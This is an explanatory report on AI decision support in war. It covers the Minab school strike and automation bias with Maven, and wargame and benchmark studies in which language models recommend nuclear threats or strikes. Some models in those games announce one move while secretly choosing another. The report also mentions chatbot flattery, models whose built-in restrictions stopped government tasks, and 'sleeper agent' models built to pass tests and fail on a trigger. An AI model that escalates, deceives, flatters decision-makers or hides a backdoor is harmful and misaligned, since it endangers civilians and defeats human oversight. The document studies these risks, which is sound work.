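Bloomberg's sources described trust of that kind. Some users at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence. If they left the Minab site unchecked because they saw no warning about it, that was an omission error. (If they attacked because Maven recommended the site, they also made a commission error.)

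In Skitka's flight simulator, the computer usually announced the events that students were supposed to notice, so its silence was some evidence that nothing had happened. In the Minab strike, by contrast, Maven's users seem to have trusted a check that it did not perform.

| What the software does | Warnings | Records without a warning | Out-of-date records among them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flags 80% of stale records, with no false alarms | 40 | 960 | 10 (1%) |
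| Does not check for stale records | 0 | 1,000 | 50 (5%) |

A single record without a warning looks the same on the screen in both cases. Someone looking at the whole list would have a clue that the check wasn't working, because it should have produced about 40 warnings and produced none.

The officials told Bloomberg that it was unclear why users expected Maven to find stale records. Palantir's marketing may be part of the reason, because the company's 2023 product sheet for its target-management software advertised warnings about the age of intelligence. No public account shows whether Central Command used that feature, and it might not have helped. If the software had dated the Minab entry by its last review, the entry would have looked current, because it had been reviewed repeatedly without being corrected.

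CNN's account is hard to reconcile with automation bias as the main explanation, because commanders who knew the intelligence was old and went ahead anyway were not misled by a missing warning. Both accounts could be true of different people. A planner may have trusted the software while a commander several ranks above had heard that the files were out of date. But trust in Maven explains less of what happened if many of the people involved knew about the problem.

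### Palantir's reply

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" or for finding flaws in the intelligence. Its spokesperson added that nothing showed that the software was at fault. Two people familiar with the company's Pentagon contracts said the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the information that goes into Maven.

This is a good answer about the data, because Palantir did not label the school as a naval facility and could not have made the DIA correct its records. It is a weaker answer about the design of the software, which let staff do hours of work on a target list in minutes. When software helps staff use old records faster, it is more important to show them how old the records are.

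After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work said the features had already caught some anomalies. So some automated checking was possible within months, though this does not prove that the same check was practical in February or would have flagged the school. No public figures show how many out-of-date records the new features miss. The features also give users more reason to feel reassured when nothing is flagged, even though ten out-of-date records would still get through in the example above.

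### Would the missiles have hit the school anyway?

We can test the importance of each reported failure by asking whether the strike would still have happened without it if the other failures had remained. The answers below are judgements based on incomplete evidence.

| Reported failure | What if it had not happened? | Would the school still have been a target? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old military designation | The database lists a school | Almost certainly not |
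| 2019 note in an unlinked tool | The planners read the note | Probably not |
| Inadequate check of the imagery | An analyst compares pictures from 2013 and 2018 | Probably not |
| Cuts to civilian-harm staff | Central Command still has ten specialists | Uncertain, since planners might not have consulted them |
| Pressure to hit 1,000 targets in a day | Staff have more time for each target | Uncertain, since they might not have used it to check |
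| Trust in a missing warning | Users know that Maven does not look for stale records | Uncertain, since they would still have had to check by hand |
| Maven's reported recommendation | Staff build the list by hand from the same database | Quite possibly |

The last row comes closest to testing AI's part in the strike. Staff working by hand would have started from the same wrong entry, for a site next to a base they badly wanted to hit. Building the list more slowly would have given them more chances to check a map, but people had already reviewed the entry several times without correcting it.

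Defense One (2026) argues that the strike is evidence that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate it. Bloomberg's sources partly support this, saying the pace of the first day left less time for additional confirmations. But the political demand for an overwhelming opening attack also set that pace. The argument would be stronger if the Pentagon released figures showing that staff found fewer stale records with Maven than without it.

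A version of Maven that compared its targets with public maps might well have saved the school. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that they wanted automated checks like this. The strike is therefore a strong reason to find out which checks the software performs before relying on them, but not a simple argument for using less AI in targeting.

According to Reuters' account of the UN report, the United States relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Other accounts of the report do not mention this. If it is true, several of these answers could change, because a recent tip may have prompted the attack. Correcting the old entry would then have helped only if somebody had compared the tip with the corrected record.

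### The UN mission and the question of recklessness

In its report, published on 17 September, the UN mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a missile aimed at the base that missed. That does not mean the planners knew the building was a school.

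The mission instead found that the United States had acted recklessly, "being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", and that its failure to verify the target went beyond negligence. The mission interviewed 73 people for the whole report, which also covered Iran's repression of protesters, and studied satellite images, videos and weapon fragments. It cited civil society organisations that considered outdated intelligence and other failures of verification the most likely cause of the error. The mission's evidence is good support for the finding that the building was recognisable as a school, but weaker support for conclusions about what particular officers knew. CNN's report of ignored warnings, if correct, would be stronger evidence of recklessness.

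The White House and the State Department rejected the findings. Their published responses attacked the UN Human Rights Council, which had set up the mission, and did not explain how the school had become a target.

Trust in Maven would not necessarily excuse anyone. A planner who believed the software had checked the records may have been less aware of the risk, but the planner's superiors were responsible for knowing whether it had. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In November, *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, by the legal scholars Amann and Dannenbaum (2026), still relied on the available evidence, without the Pentagon's findings.

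More than 120 House Democrats wrote to Hegseth in March to ask what part Maven and other AI tools had played in identifying the site. In October Representative Jason Crow asked him to say by October 26 when the investigation would be published. By early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published either the report or an answer about Maven.

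## What happens when AI advises in crises and nuclear command?

The rules of a simulated crisis strongly affect how often language models turn to nuclear weapons. In one 2026 study they did so in nearly every game, and in another they threatened or used nuclear force in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers. No public experiment has measured what a leader does after receiving such advice from a model. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but those statements don't rule out using software in any of the steps before it.

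### Why strategic advice is hard to check

Nobody can test AI advice about a nuclear crisis the way they test image-recognition software. Testers can score that software on thousands of trucks they have already identified, and an analyst who doubts that a truck is a missile launcher can look for another photograph. There have been few nuclear crises, and none between great powers has ended in nuclear use. Those crises also have no agreed right answers to score advice against. Historians still argue about whether threats or concessions did more to end the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and nobody can rerun it with a different president.

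Testers have too few similar crises to calibrate a forecast that the other side will back down, although they can calibrate a detection score. Erskine warns in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, a report for the Australian government, that decision-support software could bring unwarranted certainty to judgements about going to war.

Opponents also adapt to how an AI system advises. A government that learns that its rival's AI adviser always favours restraint can push harder, whereas a truck doesn't change in response to how software classifies it.

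With so few cases to learn from, a model may repeat history. League and Dawson, who work at the US nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, ran Napoleonic wargames for *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026). The AI playing France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what else had happened in the game.

### The simulations of 2024

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) started much of the alarm. In each simulation, one language model played the leaders of eight invented nations for 14 simulated days, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, ten times in each of three scenarios, and scored actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike. All five models escalated at first, and none significantly de-escalated over the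 two weeks. In the scenario that began without a conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26.

The commercial chatbots rarely launched nuclear strikes. Such strikes made up about 0.2 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions in that scenario, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none in any scenario. GPT-4-Base, a raw model without the training that teaches a chatbot to follow instructions and avoid harm, launched them far more often. They made up about 7 per cent of its actions, and its explanation for one was "We have it! Let's use it."

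*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 107 national security experts playing in 21 teams. Each team advised a US president during a simulated standoff with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 did so for 8. Another version of the study, with 214 experts, reports the same broad pattern.

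When the briefing included the president's priorities (to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order), GPT-3.5 fired on the Chinese vessels in about 17 more games out of every 100. The models were also supposed to imitate particular advisers, but whether those advisers were described as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference.

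In a Taiwan Strait game that the National Security Institute described in *NSI Cyber and Tech Center Publishes New Report on Findings* (2024), however, the human players were consistently more aggressive than the AI.

All these models are now obsolete. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that in 2025 Xu and colleagues found similar escalation in 12 newer models, but those are now old too.

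### Nuclear games in 2026

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

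At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent). King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the same percentage for nuclear threats, a much milder claim, and Payne's paper gives 95 per cent for both. All-out nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe action, and a rule that simulated accidents escalated it to all-out war.

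No model ever made a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time after nuclear threats or strikes.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when there was a deadline. Without a deadline, it lost all four of its games against the other models because they learned to exploit its restraint. With a deadline, it won six of its eight games, and it used tactical nuclear weapons in every one. A tester who had seen only the games without deadlines might have called it safe. Payne concedes that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so time pressure may not explain the whole change.

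The game's rules probably explain much of the escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the higher step on the escalation ladder gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a side with enough territory won. A player trying to win therefore had good reason to escalate and little reason to concede. Payne also gave the leaders personalities, one of them unpredictable and tolerant of risk, so a model might have threatened nuclear war because that fit its assigned character.

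League and Dawson's own nuclear game supports this suspicion. Two nuclear powers had a border dispute, and the AI players set their own aims and described their moves in free text. The players avoided war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes began only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they do not know whether the earlier games stayed peaceful because the players could choose their own aims or because they could choose their own moves.

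In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), which League and Dawson quote, Panda and Reddie think instead that models learn to escalate from training texts full of deterrence theory and coercion. League and Dawson propose running one model a few hundred times, with and without assigned goals and a fixed menu of moves, to find out how much the game itself contributes to escalation.

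The largest test avoids some of these problems by asking single questions instead of playing a game. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight American and Chinese models 151 scenarios written by experts. It varied the country and the wording, asked each question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack. The Chinese models ERNIE and GLM chose a nuclear option 8 per cent and 23 per cent of the time, respectively. Nearly all of these were threats. Each model recommended a nuclear attack in less than 2 per cent of its answers.

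The models' recommendations varied with the country they were advising. On average, they chose a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. This gap may reflect differences in nuclear doctrine rather than bias.

The models' inconsistency is harder to defend. When Jensen and colleagues asked each escalation question five times, changing only the order of the options, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of questions. For 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others.

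The language of the question can affect whether a model launches. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) compared how often models launched when given the same scenarios in different languages. In two of the scenarios, three Claude models launched in 52 of 180 English runs but 5 of 180 Japanese ones. Other models, including GPT-5.2, launched nearly every time in any language.

### From a game to a leader's briefing

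These tests show that a model's recommendation can change for reasons unrelated to the crisis. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five. If five staff officers each ask it the same question, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one gets that recommendation. An officer who wants that recommendation can also repeat the question until the model gives it.

These tests do not show what a leader would do with the advice. A player's choice takes effect at once, whereas staff, ministers or the leader can reject an adviser's proposal. An adviser can also suggest telephoning the other side or waiting for better intelligence. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, the models chose it 19 per cent of the time, and their alternatives mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them. The benchmark also has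 no human answers, so nobody knows whether 23 per cent is more or less than generals would recommend.

A military would also give the model its own instructions, which can greatly change how much it escalates. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with a small model from the French company Mistral. When they told it to think about de-escalation before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57 per cent. Making its output less random cut the score by 48 per cent. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

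That is a fair reply to the claim that models inevitably escalate, although it is based on one small model. But if fifty words can make a model calmer, a different instruction of that length can probably make it more aggressive. A lower score also doesn't necessarily mean better advice. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims, and in Payne's open-ended games the most restrained model lost every time it played a different model.

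### How advice could lead to escalation

One danger is that software shortens the time for deliberation. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, fears that leaders may feel compelled to authorise a response before they fully understand the situation. Suppose each side takes two hours to interpret the other's last move and answer it. Six moves then take 12 hours, during which diplomats can talk and leaders can calm down. If software cuts the time for each answer to ten minutes, the same six moves take one hour. Either side could use the time it saves to think, but may not dare to if it expects the other to act immediately.

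The software may also confirm what leaders already believe. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. A president who asks how to show resolve will probably get a list of ways to do it, and may take the list as independent support for showing resolve.

The evidence from crisis simulations is indirect. In some questions, Jensen and colleagues told the models that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. This raised the share of nuclear recommendations by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for two other models, but had no significant effect on the remaining five. Asking a model to play several advisers may not produce real disagreement. In Lamparth and colleagues' simulations, the imaginary experts rarely contradicted one another, even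 when the instructions stressed that they had to discuss the options, a pattern the researchers called "farcical harmony". Human advisers flatter too, but a leader's staff usually includes rivals who are eager to challenge each other.

Escalation could also result if both sides rely on similar systems. Suppose one country's analysts have a 10 per cent chance of mistaking an exercise for preparations to attack, and the other country's analysts have the same chance of misreading the response. If the mistakes are independent, both happen 1 per cent of the time. If both countries use a model with the same blind spot, both mistakes could happen close to 10 per cent of the time.

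Researchers have barely tested whether escalation depends on the two sides using the same model or different ones. In Payne's games, Claude playing against itself used nuclear weapons on turn 4, and the game ended on turn 7. GPT-5.2 playing against itself lasted 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. Each model played itself only once, and the scenarios were different. Rivera and colleagues always gave all eight nations the same model, so their results cannot show whether a mixture would have been safer.

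### Petrov's false alarm

AI might also slow a crisis by exposing a mistake. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when the Soviet satellite warning system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. The computer rated the alert highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, that the warning system was new, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the alert.

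Petrov later said he had been far from certain. He did not control any missiles, and others would have had to act on his report, so nobody knows whether a more trusting officer would have started a war.

Modern software could have helped Petrov by comparing the alert, within seconds, with the angle of the sun, the radar data and a record of earlier faults, unaffected by fatigue or fear. But the training data from earlier nights might not have included this kind of reflection. Petrov's argument about the five missiles also concerned American intentions, which no sensor measures. A language model would probably make the same argument today, but because his story is so well known, this would be weak evidence of good judgement in an unfamiliar crisis.

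Asking software whether an alarm is real raises a deeper problem, because the answer depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. This is true even of a warning system that detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one night in a thousand.

| Assumed chance of an attack that night | Chance that the alarm is real |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% |

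The left-hand column can't be filled in from data, because no such attack has ever happened. Somebody has to choose a number, and fear may influence them. Three weeks before Petrov's alarm, Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner, and relations with Washington were very bad. Software that took account of these tensions could have made the false alarm look more believable.

Petrov could doubt the satellite warning partly because he knew that radar had not confirmed it. Software could have hidden this disagreement by combining all the sources into a single probability. Showing him each source separately would have made the warning easier to doubt.

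Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes, whose work Erskine's report summarises, hope AI could also help leaders recognise when an opponent is acting out of fear. They explore the idea through the Cuban missile crisis and Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that alarmed some Soviet officials. These thought experiments show how AI might help, but not how often it would.

### What nuclear powers have promised

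On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was the first time the United States and China had said so together. Jensen and colleagues count Russia, Britain, France, India and Pakistan among the states that have made similar commitments in some form. Israel and North Korea are the only nuclear-armed states not included. The US–Chinese statement is not a treaty and has no means of verification, so it is limited evidence of what either side will do.

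The statement also covers only the final decision. Software could still report that missiles are coming, estimate what they will hit and rank the possible responses. A president with ten minutes to decide and one recommended option on the screen would still control the decision as the statement defines it.

The United States, Britain and France had promised more in 2022, when they committed to human control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to warning and analysis. But the three countries did not specify which actions are critical or how closely a person must check the software's work, and they did not rule out AI in either role.

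More detailed rules may exist in secret. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists says that, as far as his organisation can tell, the Pentagon has no standing guidance on whether or how to use AI in nuclear command and communications (Hirsh, 2025, *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*).

RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that AI will matter most by changing how people think about escalation and risk, not by making launch decisions. If that is right, the firmest promises, which are to keep humans in control of launch decisions, address the smallest part of the danger.

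These promises also don't cover conventional systems. According to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, even Project Maven's image recognition, or a language model that helps plan missions, can amplify other information that shapes nuclear decisions. Suppose targeting software recommends a conventional strike on a missile base, and nobody notices that the base also holds nuclear weapons. The other side might mistake the strike for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. At that point, both governments would still have kept their promises, because neither would have decided to use a nuclear weapon.

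## Which safeguards are required, and which work?

Most rules written specifically for military AI apply to weapons, and several of them don't cover software that only recommends a target. The laws of war bind people who act on a recommendation but set no minimum for how carefully they must check it. The best-supported of the proposed remedies is to make people examine the evidence themselves before they accept an answer, but this takes more time than most of the others. Nearly all the research comes from outside the military.

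### What the rules cover

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It governs "autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems" and requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Kahn defends this flexible wording because it can cover very different systems while keeping people responsible.

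Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. A missile that chose its own target would have to meet the directive's requirements, but headquarters software that put the same target at the top of an officer's list would not. This boundary is odd because the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that cue and prioritise targets for an operator. The same ranking function could therefore fall under the directive in a missile battery but not in a command post.

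On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. One aim of the order, as quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office, is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth in a letter how he would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or left commanders less room for judgement. The deadline was 3 September, but by early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version.

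The update may or may not close the gap. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the directive to include rules for decision support. CSIS discusses treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system, which would presumably include some of the software. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favours the narrower step of tightening the existing definitions.

The duty of precaution in the laws of war has no such gap. Under Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. The duty falls on people, whatever tools they use. (The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but the ICRC considers the duty customary law that binds every state.)

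The word "feasible" is hard to apply because it specifies neither a number of minutes nor a number of sources. A commander under attack can argue that a longer check was not feasible. But if software can compare a target with public maps in seconds, it is harder to argue that this check was not feasible. Blanchard and Bruun raise the related legal question of how far someone may rely on AI for the legal assessment itself before becoming a passive approver.

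Britain's JSP 936, a November 2024 Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI, covers AI across the ministry, so it applies to decision support. It directs parts of the ministry to appoint senior officers responsible for the ethical use of AI. Because it is an internal instruction, it gives outsiders no way to enforce it.

Two international texts mention automation bias. One is the 2023 Political Declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. In it, governments agree to train personnel who "use or approve the use" of such systems, partly "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". Kahn and colleagues quote the clause in full. The clause usefully covers people who approve the use of these systems and isn't limited to weapons, but the declaration is not legally binding.

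The other text comes from UN talks on autonomous weapons. Under a draft from May 2025, states would "implement measures to detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Even a binding version would not clearly cover a system that only advises an officer. The negotiators also work by consensus, so a single state can block a text. Blanchard and Bruun write that governments could add decision support to these talks, start a separate process for it, or take no specific approach. A separate process could focus on how people use advice but would have to start from nothing.

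### Training and qualification

Governments have promised training more often than any other remedy. In theory, an operator who knows where a system fails will check those cases more carefully. The West Point results fit this theory but don't prove it. The nine-country survey suggests that a little general knowledge of AI may make people rely on it more.

Warning people that a machine can fail is not enough. Skitka's students were warned and still followed most of the wrong instructions. A course is more likely to help if trainees work through the real system's past mistakes, including the ones they miss. A one-day course for all of Maven's 100,000 users would take more than 400 person-years of work. Limiting it to people who handle targets would take far less time.

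CSET, the Georgetown research centre, also recommends exams for operators involved in lethal operations and regular certification of their units, but it does not report a trial of either measure.

An exam could measure how many machine errors an operator catches. Suppose it contains ten planted errors and the pass mark is eight. An operator who normally catches half of all errors would pass about 5 per cent of the time, and one who catches 90 per cent would pass about 93 per cent of the time. If one case in ten contains an error, as might happen with a fairly poor system, the exam needs 100 cases, which would take more than eight hours at five minutes each. Examiners could shorten it by making errors more common, but candidates would then be more alert than they are at work.

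A qualification could also go out of date quickly if new models enter service within 30 days of release, as Hegseth wants.

### Judging before seeing the answer

Another remedy is to make the analyst record a judgement before seeing the software's output. This gives the analyst a reason to look at the photograph and makes any disagreement with the software visible.

The best-known direct test is *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos. They asked 199 people to make decisions about food with an AI's help. Some participants had to decide before seeing the advice, wait for it or request it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than showing an explanation alone did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, which is a problem for any armed force that judges software by how many people use it.

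Romeo and Conti reach a similar conclusion in their 2025 review. They consider increasing users' engagement the most promising intervention, because people who put more effort into checking advice are less complacent when it is wrong.

Making a judgement first does not always protect people from a machine's influence, however. Holbrook's participants also answered first, and the robot still persuaded many of them to give up right answers. In targeting, an analyst who changes an answer should probably have to cite the evidence that prompted the change.

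At the average pace of the Iran war, 342 targets a day, ten extra minutes per target would take 57 hours of work a day, or about five people on 12-hour shifts. A large military can easily staff that. Applying the same rule to detection would take much more work, since somebody would have to search every image without the yellow boxes. Searching a random sample that way would at least show how often the software misses things.

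### Why explanations can increase misplaced trust

Explanations seem to be an easier safeguard, but they help people separate right answers from wrong ones only if they are less convincing when the answer is wrong. For example, an analyst can check the software's reasons for identifying a truck as a launcher. If the explanations are equally convincing whether the software is right or wrong, people will accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones.

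*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Romeo and Conti's review adds that explanations can reinforce misplaced trust when they are too technical or too simple, especially among less experienced people who know little about AI.

An average can hide the harm that explanations cause. In an invented example, a reviewer checks 1,000 proposed targets, 50 of them wrong, and explanations make the reviewer more likely to accept any target, right or wrong.

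| Per 1,000 proposed targets | Without explanations | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong targets rejected | 20 | 10 |
| Wrong targets approved | 30 | 40 |
| Right targets rejected | 95 | 38 |
| Total errors | 125 | 78 |

Even if ten more wrong targets got through, a developer could truthfully report that explanations cut errors by more than a third. A breakdown like this one would show whether the explanations in *Black Box Warfare* helped.

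Language models make the problem worse because they can produce a fluent argument for almost anything. CSET warns that they may invent justifications and make people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want systems to keep a readable and "faithful" record of the model's reasoning, meaning one that reflects how the model reached its answer. Such records would help investigators afterwards, but an officer with two minutes to decide would probably get more from the photograph itself, its date, and the strongest evidence against the recommendation.

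### Dates, sources and second reviewers

A label showing the age and origin of each piece of evidence takes a few seconds to read and lets a reviewer notice that the only picture is seven years old, or that two reports come from the same photograph. There is no published trial of such labels in targeting. The label should give the date of the underlying evidence, because the date of the last review would have made the Minab entry look current. Staff may also learn to ignore a warning that appears on half of all targets. A stricter design would block approval until someone looked at newer imagery, though that could take hours if no satellite was in position.

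A mandatory second review takes about as much work as the first, and its value depends on whether the second person works independently. In Skitka's study, pairs did not do significantly better than people working alone. A second reviewer who sees that a colleague has already approved a target has a reason to check it less carefully. Hiding the first decision would remove that reason, although both reviewers could still make the same mistake if they used the same out-of-date file.

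Rosen and Anderson-Samways would require careful human review of each AI-generated target at every stage of the targeting cycle. They would also hold a specific person in the chain of command accountable for each engagement. The experiments with pilots gave only mixed support for accountability as a safeguard. Review at every stage could also become routine, with each reviewer relying on the others.

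Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes that Congress set a minimum decision time of five seconds before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive it, and urgent defensive systems would be exempt. Five seconds might stop a person from approving by reflex, but would be too short to investigate anything. The 20-second checks that an Israeli officer described in Gaza would have met this minimum. The proposal also covers weapons, so it would not apply to systems that only give advice.

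### Reporting mistakes and testing the whole team

CSET recommends that units appoint a "responsible AI officer" to record software faults and users' mistakes, much as armed forces already record accidents. Other units could then learn about a failure before they repeat it. Each report might take only half an hour.

Past cases suggest that reporting is necessary but often not sufficient. The Patriot's problems in telling friend from foe were known for years before 2003, and at Minab an analyst's correction was in a tool that the planners did not use. A reporting system therefore needs someone with the authority to stop the software, or at least to require an answer. It should also collect near misses, because whenever a reviewer rejects a recommended target, the unit learns something about the software without anyone being harmed.

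Militaries cannot properly compare these measures until they test the person and the software together. CSET urges commanders to consider the two as a single system. Testing the software alone measures its error rate, but not how many of those errors an officer catches or how many right answers the officer overturns. The US defence act for fiscal year 2026 provides for a standard way of assessing AI models, which will have the same limitation if it leaves out their users.

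Such a test need not be large. Researchers would need about 93 planted errors with each version of the software to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the share of errors caught from 50 to 70 per cent. Twenty officers per version could see about five errors each. If a tenth of the cases were wrong, each officer would review around 50 cases, which would take a little over four hours at five minutes a case. The test would need to be somewhat larger if officers differed greatly in skill. Kahn argues that militaries are unusually well placed to run such tests because they control how their people train and work.

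A test like this has limits. Officers who know that it contains planted errors will look harder than usual. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also describe "sleeper agents", models that an enemy has altered to behave normally in tests and fail when a particular trigger appears. The result also applies to only one version of the software, so the test has to be repeated for each new model.

### Can a supplier impose limits?

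If governments don't write the rules, a company could try to set limits in its contract. Anthropic's terms barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. But the Pentagon decided in January 2026 to make AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic refused to drop its two restrictions.

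The Pentagon argued that the restrictions were unnecessary because mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal and internal policies restrict fully autonomous weapons, CBS News reported. Officials accused Anthropic of trying to impose its own views on the military. An Anthropic spokesperson told CBS News that the Pentagon's final offer contained "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will". Trump's order in June to rewrite Directive 3000.09 gives this objection some support, because it shows that a president can reopen an internal policy at any time.

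On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, writing that the military would not be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech". Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reports that Hegseth also ordered contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic and allowed six months for a handover. In court, the government's lawyers described a narrower ban that let contractors keep using Claude for work outside the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

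Anthropic's appeal brief (2026) explains that the Pentagon had issued two designations under different laws. The company therefore sued in two courts, and got opposite results. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for Anthropic. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with the company, which Lin found inconsistent with "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur".

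On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. The judges noted that the model's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. They also cited a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude from a military operation already under way. They found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, and had not punished Anthropic for its views on AI regulation.

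Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. CCIA, an industry group that had supported Anthropic in court, criticised the ruling for leaving contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk, in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

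Whatever the courts decide, a supplier's limits on use are weak when the customer can switch to another supplier, as the Pentagon did for Maven. Some of the replacement models have downloadable weights, so their makers cannot switch them off or monitor how the military uses them. Under the September ruling, a limit that works can even count against the supplier, because the judges treated Claude's refusals as evidence of risk.

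Anthropic's restrictions also did little to limit decision support. They barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare, but not for helping to rank targets for an officer to approve, and Claude was part of Maven when the Iran war began.

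## What can official documents prove about intent and capability?

Official documents are usually good evidence that a military wants a system and has paid for it, but poor evidence that the system works. The public record on Maven, for example, leaves little doubt that the Pentagon is committed to the platform and has put it into service across its commands. But the Pentagon does not appear to have published an independent test of how well Maven performs.

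### Four different claims

Someone who says a military "has" an AI system may mean that it wants one, has paid for one, has put one into service, or has one that works. Evidence for one of these claims can be weak evidence for the next. For example, DARPA wanted Deep Green and paid for it, but its budget papers did not show that the Army used the system or that the system's forecasts were right.

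| Document | What it supports best | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speech or strategy | Leaders want the capability, or want others to think so | Whether anyone has paid for it |
| Doctrine | How commanders want their forces to fight | Whether units have the equipment or follow the text |
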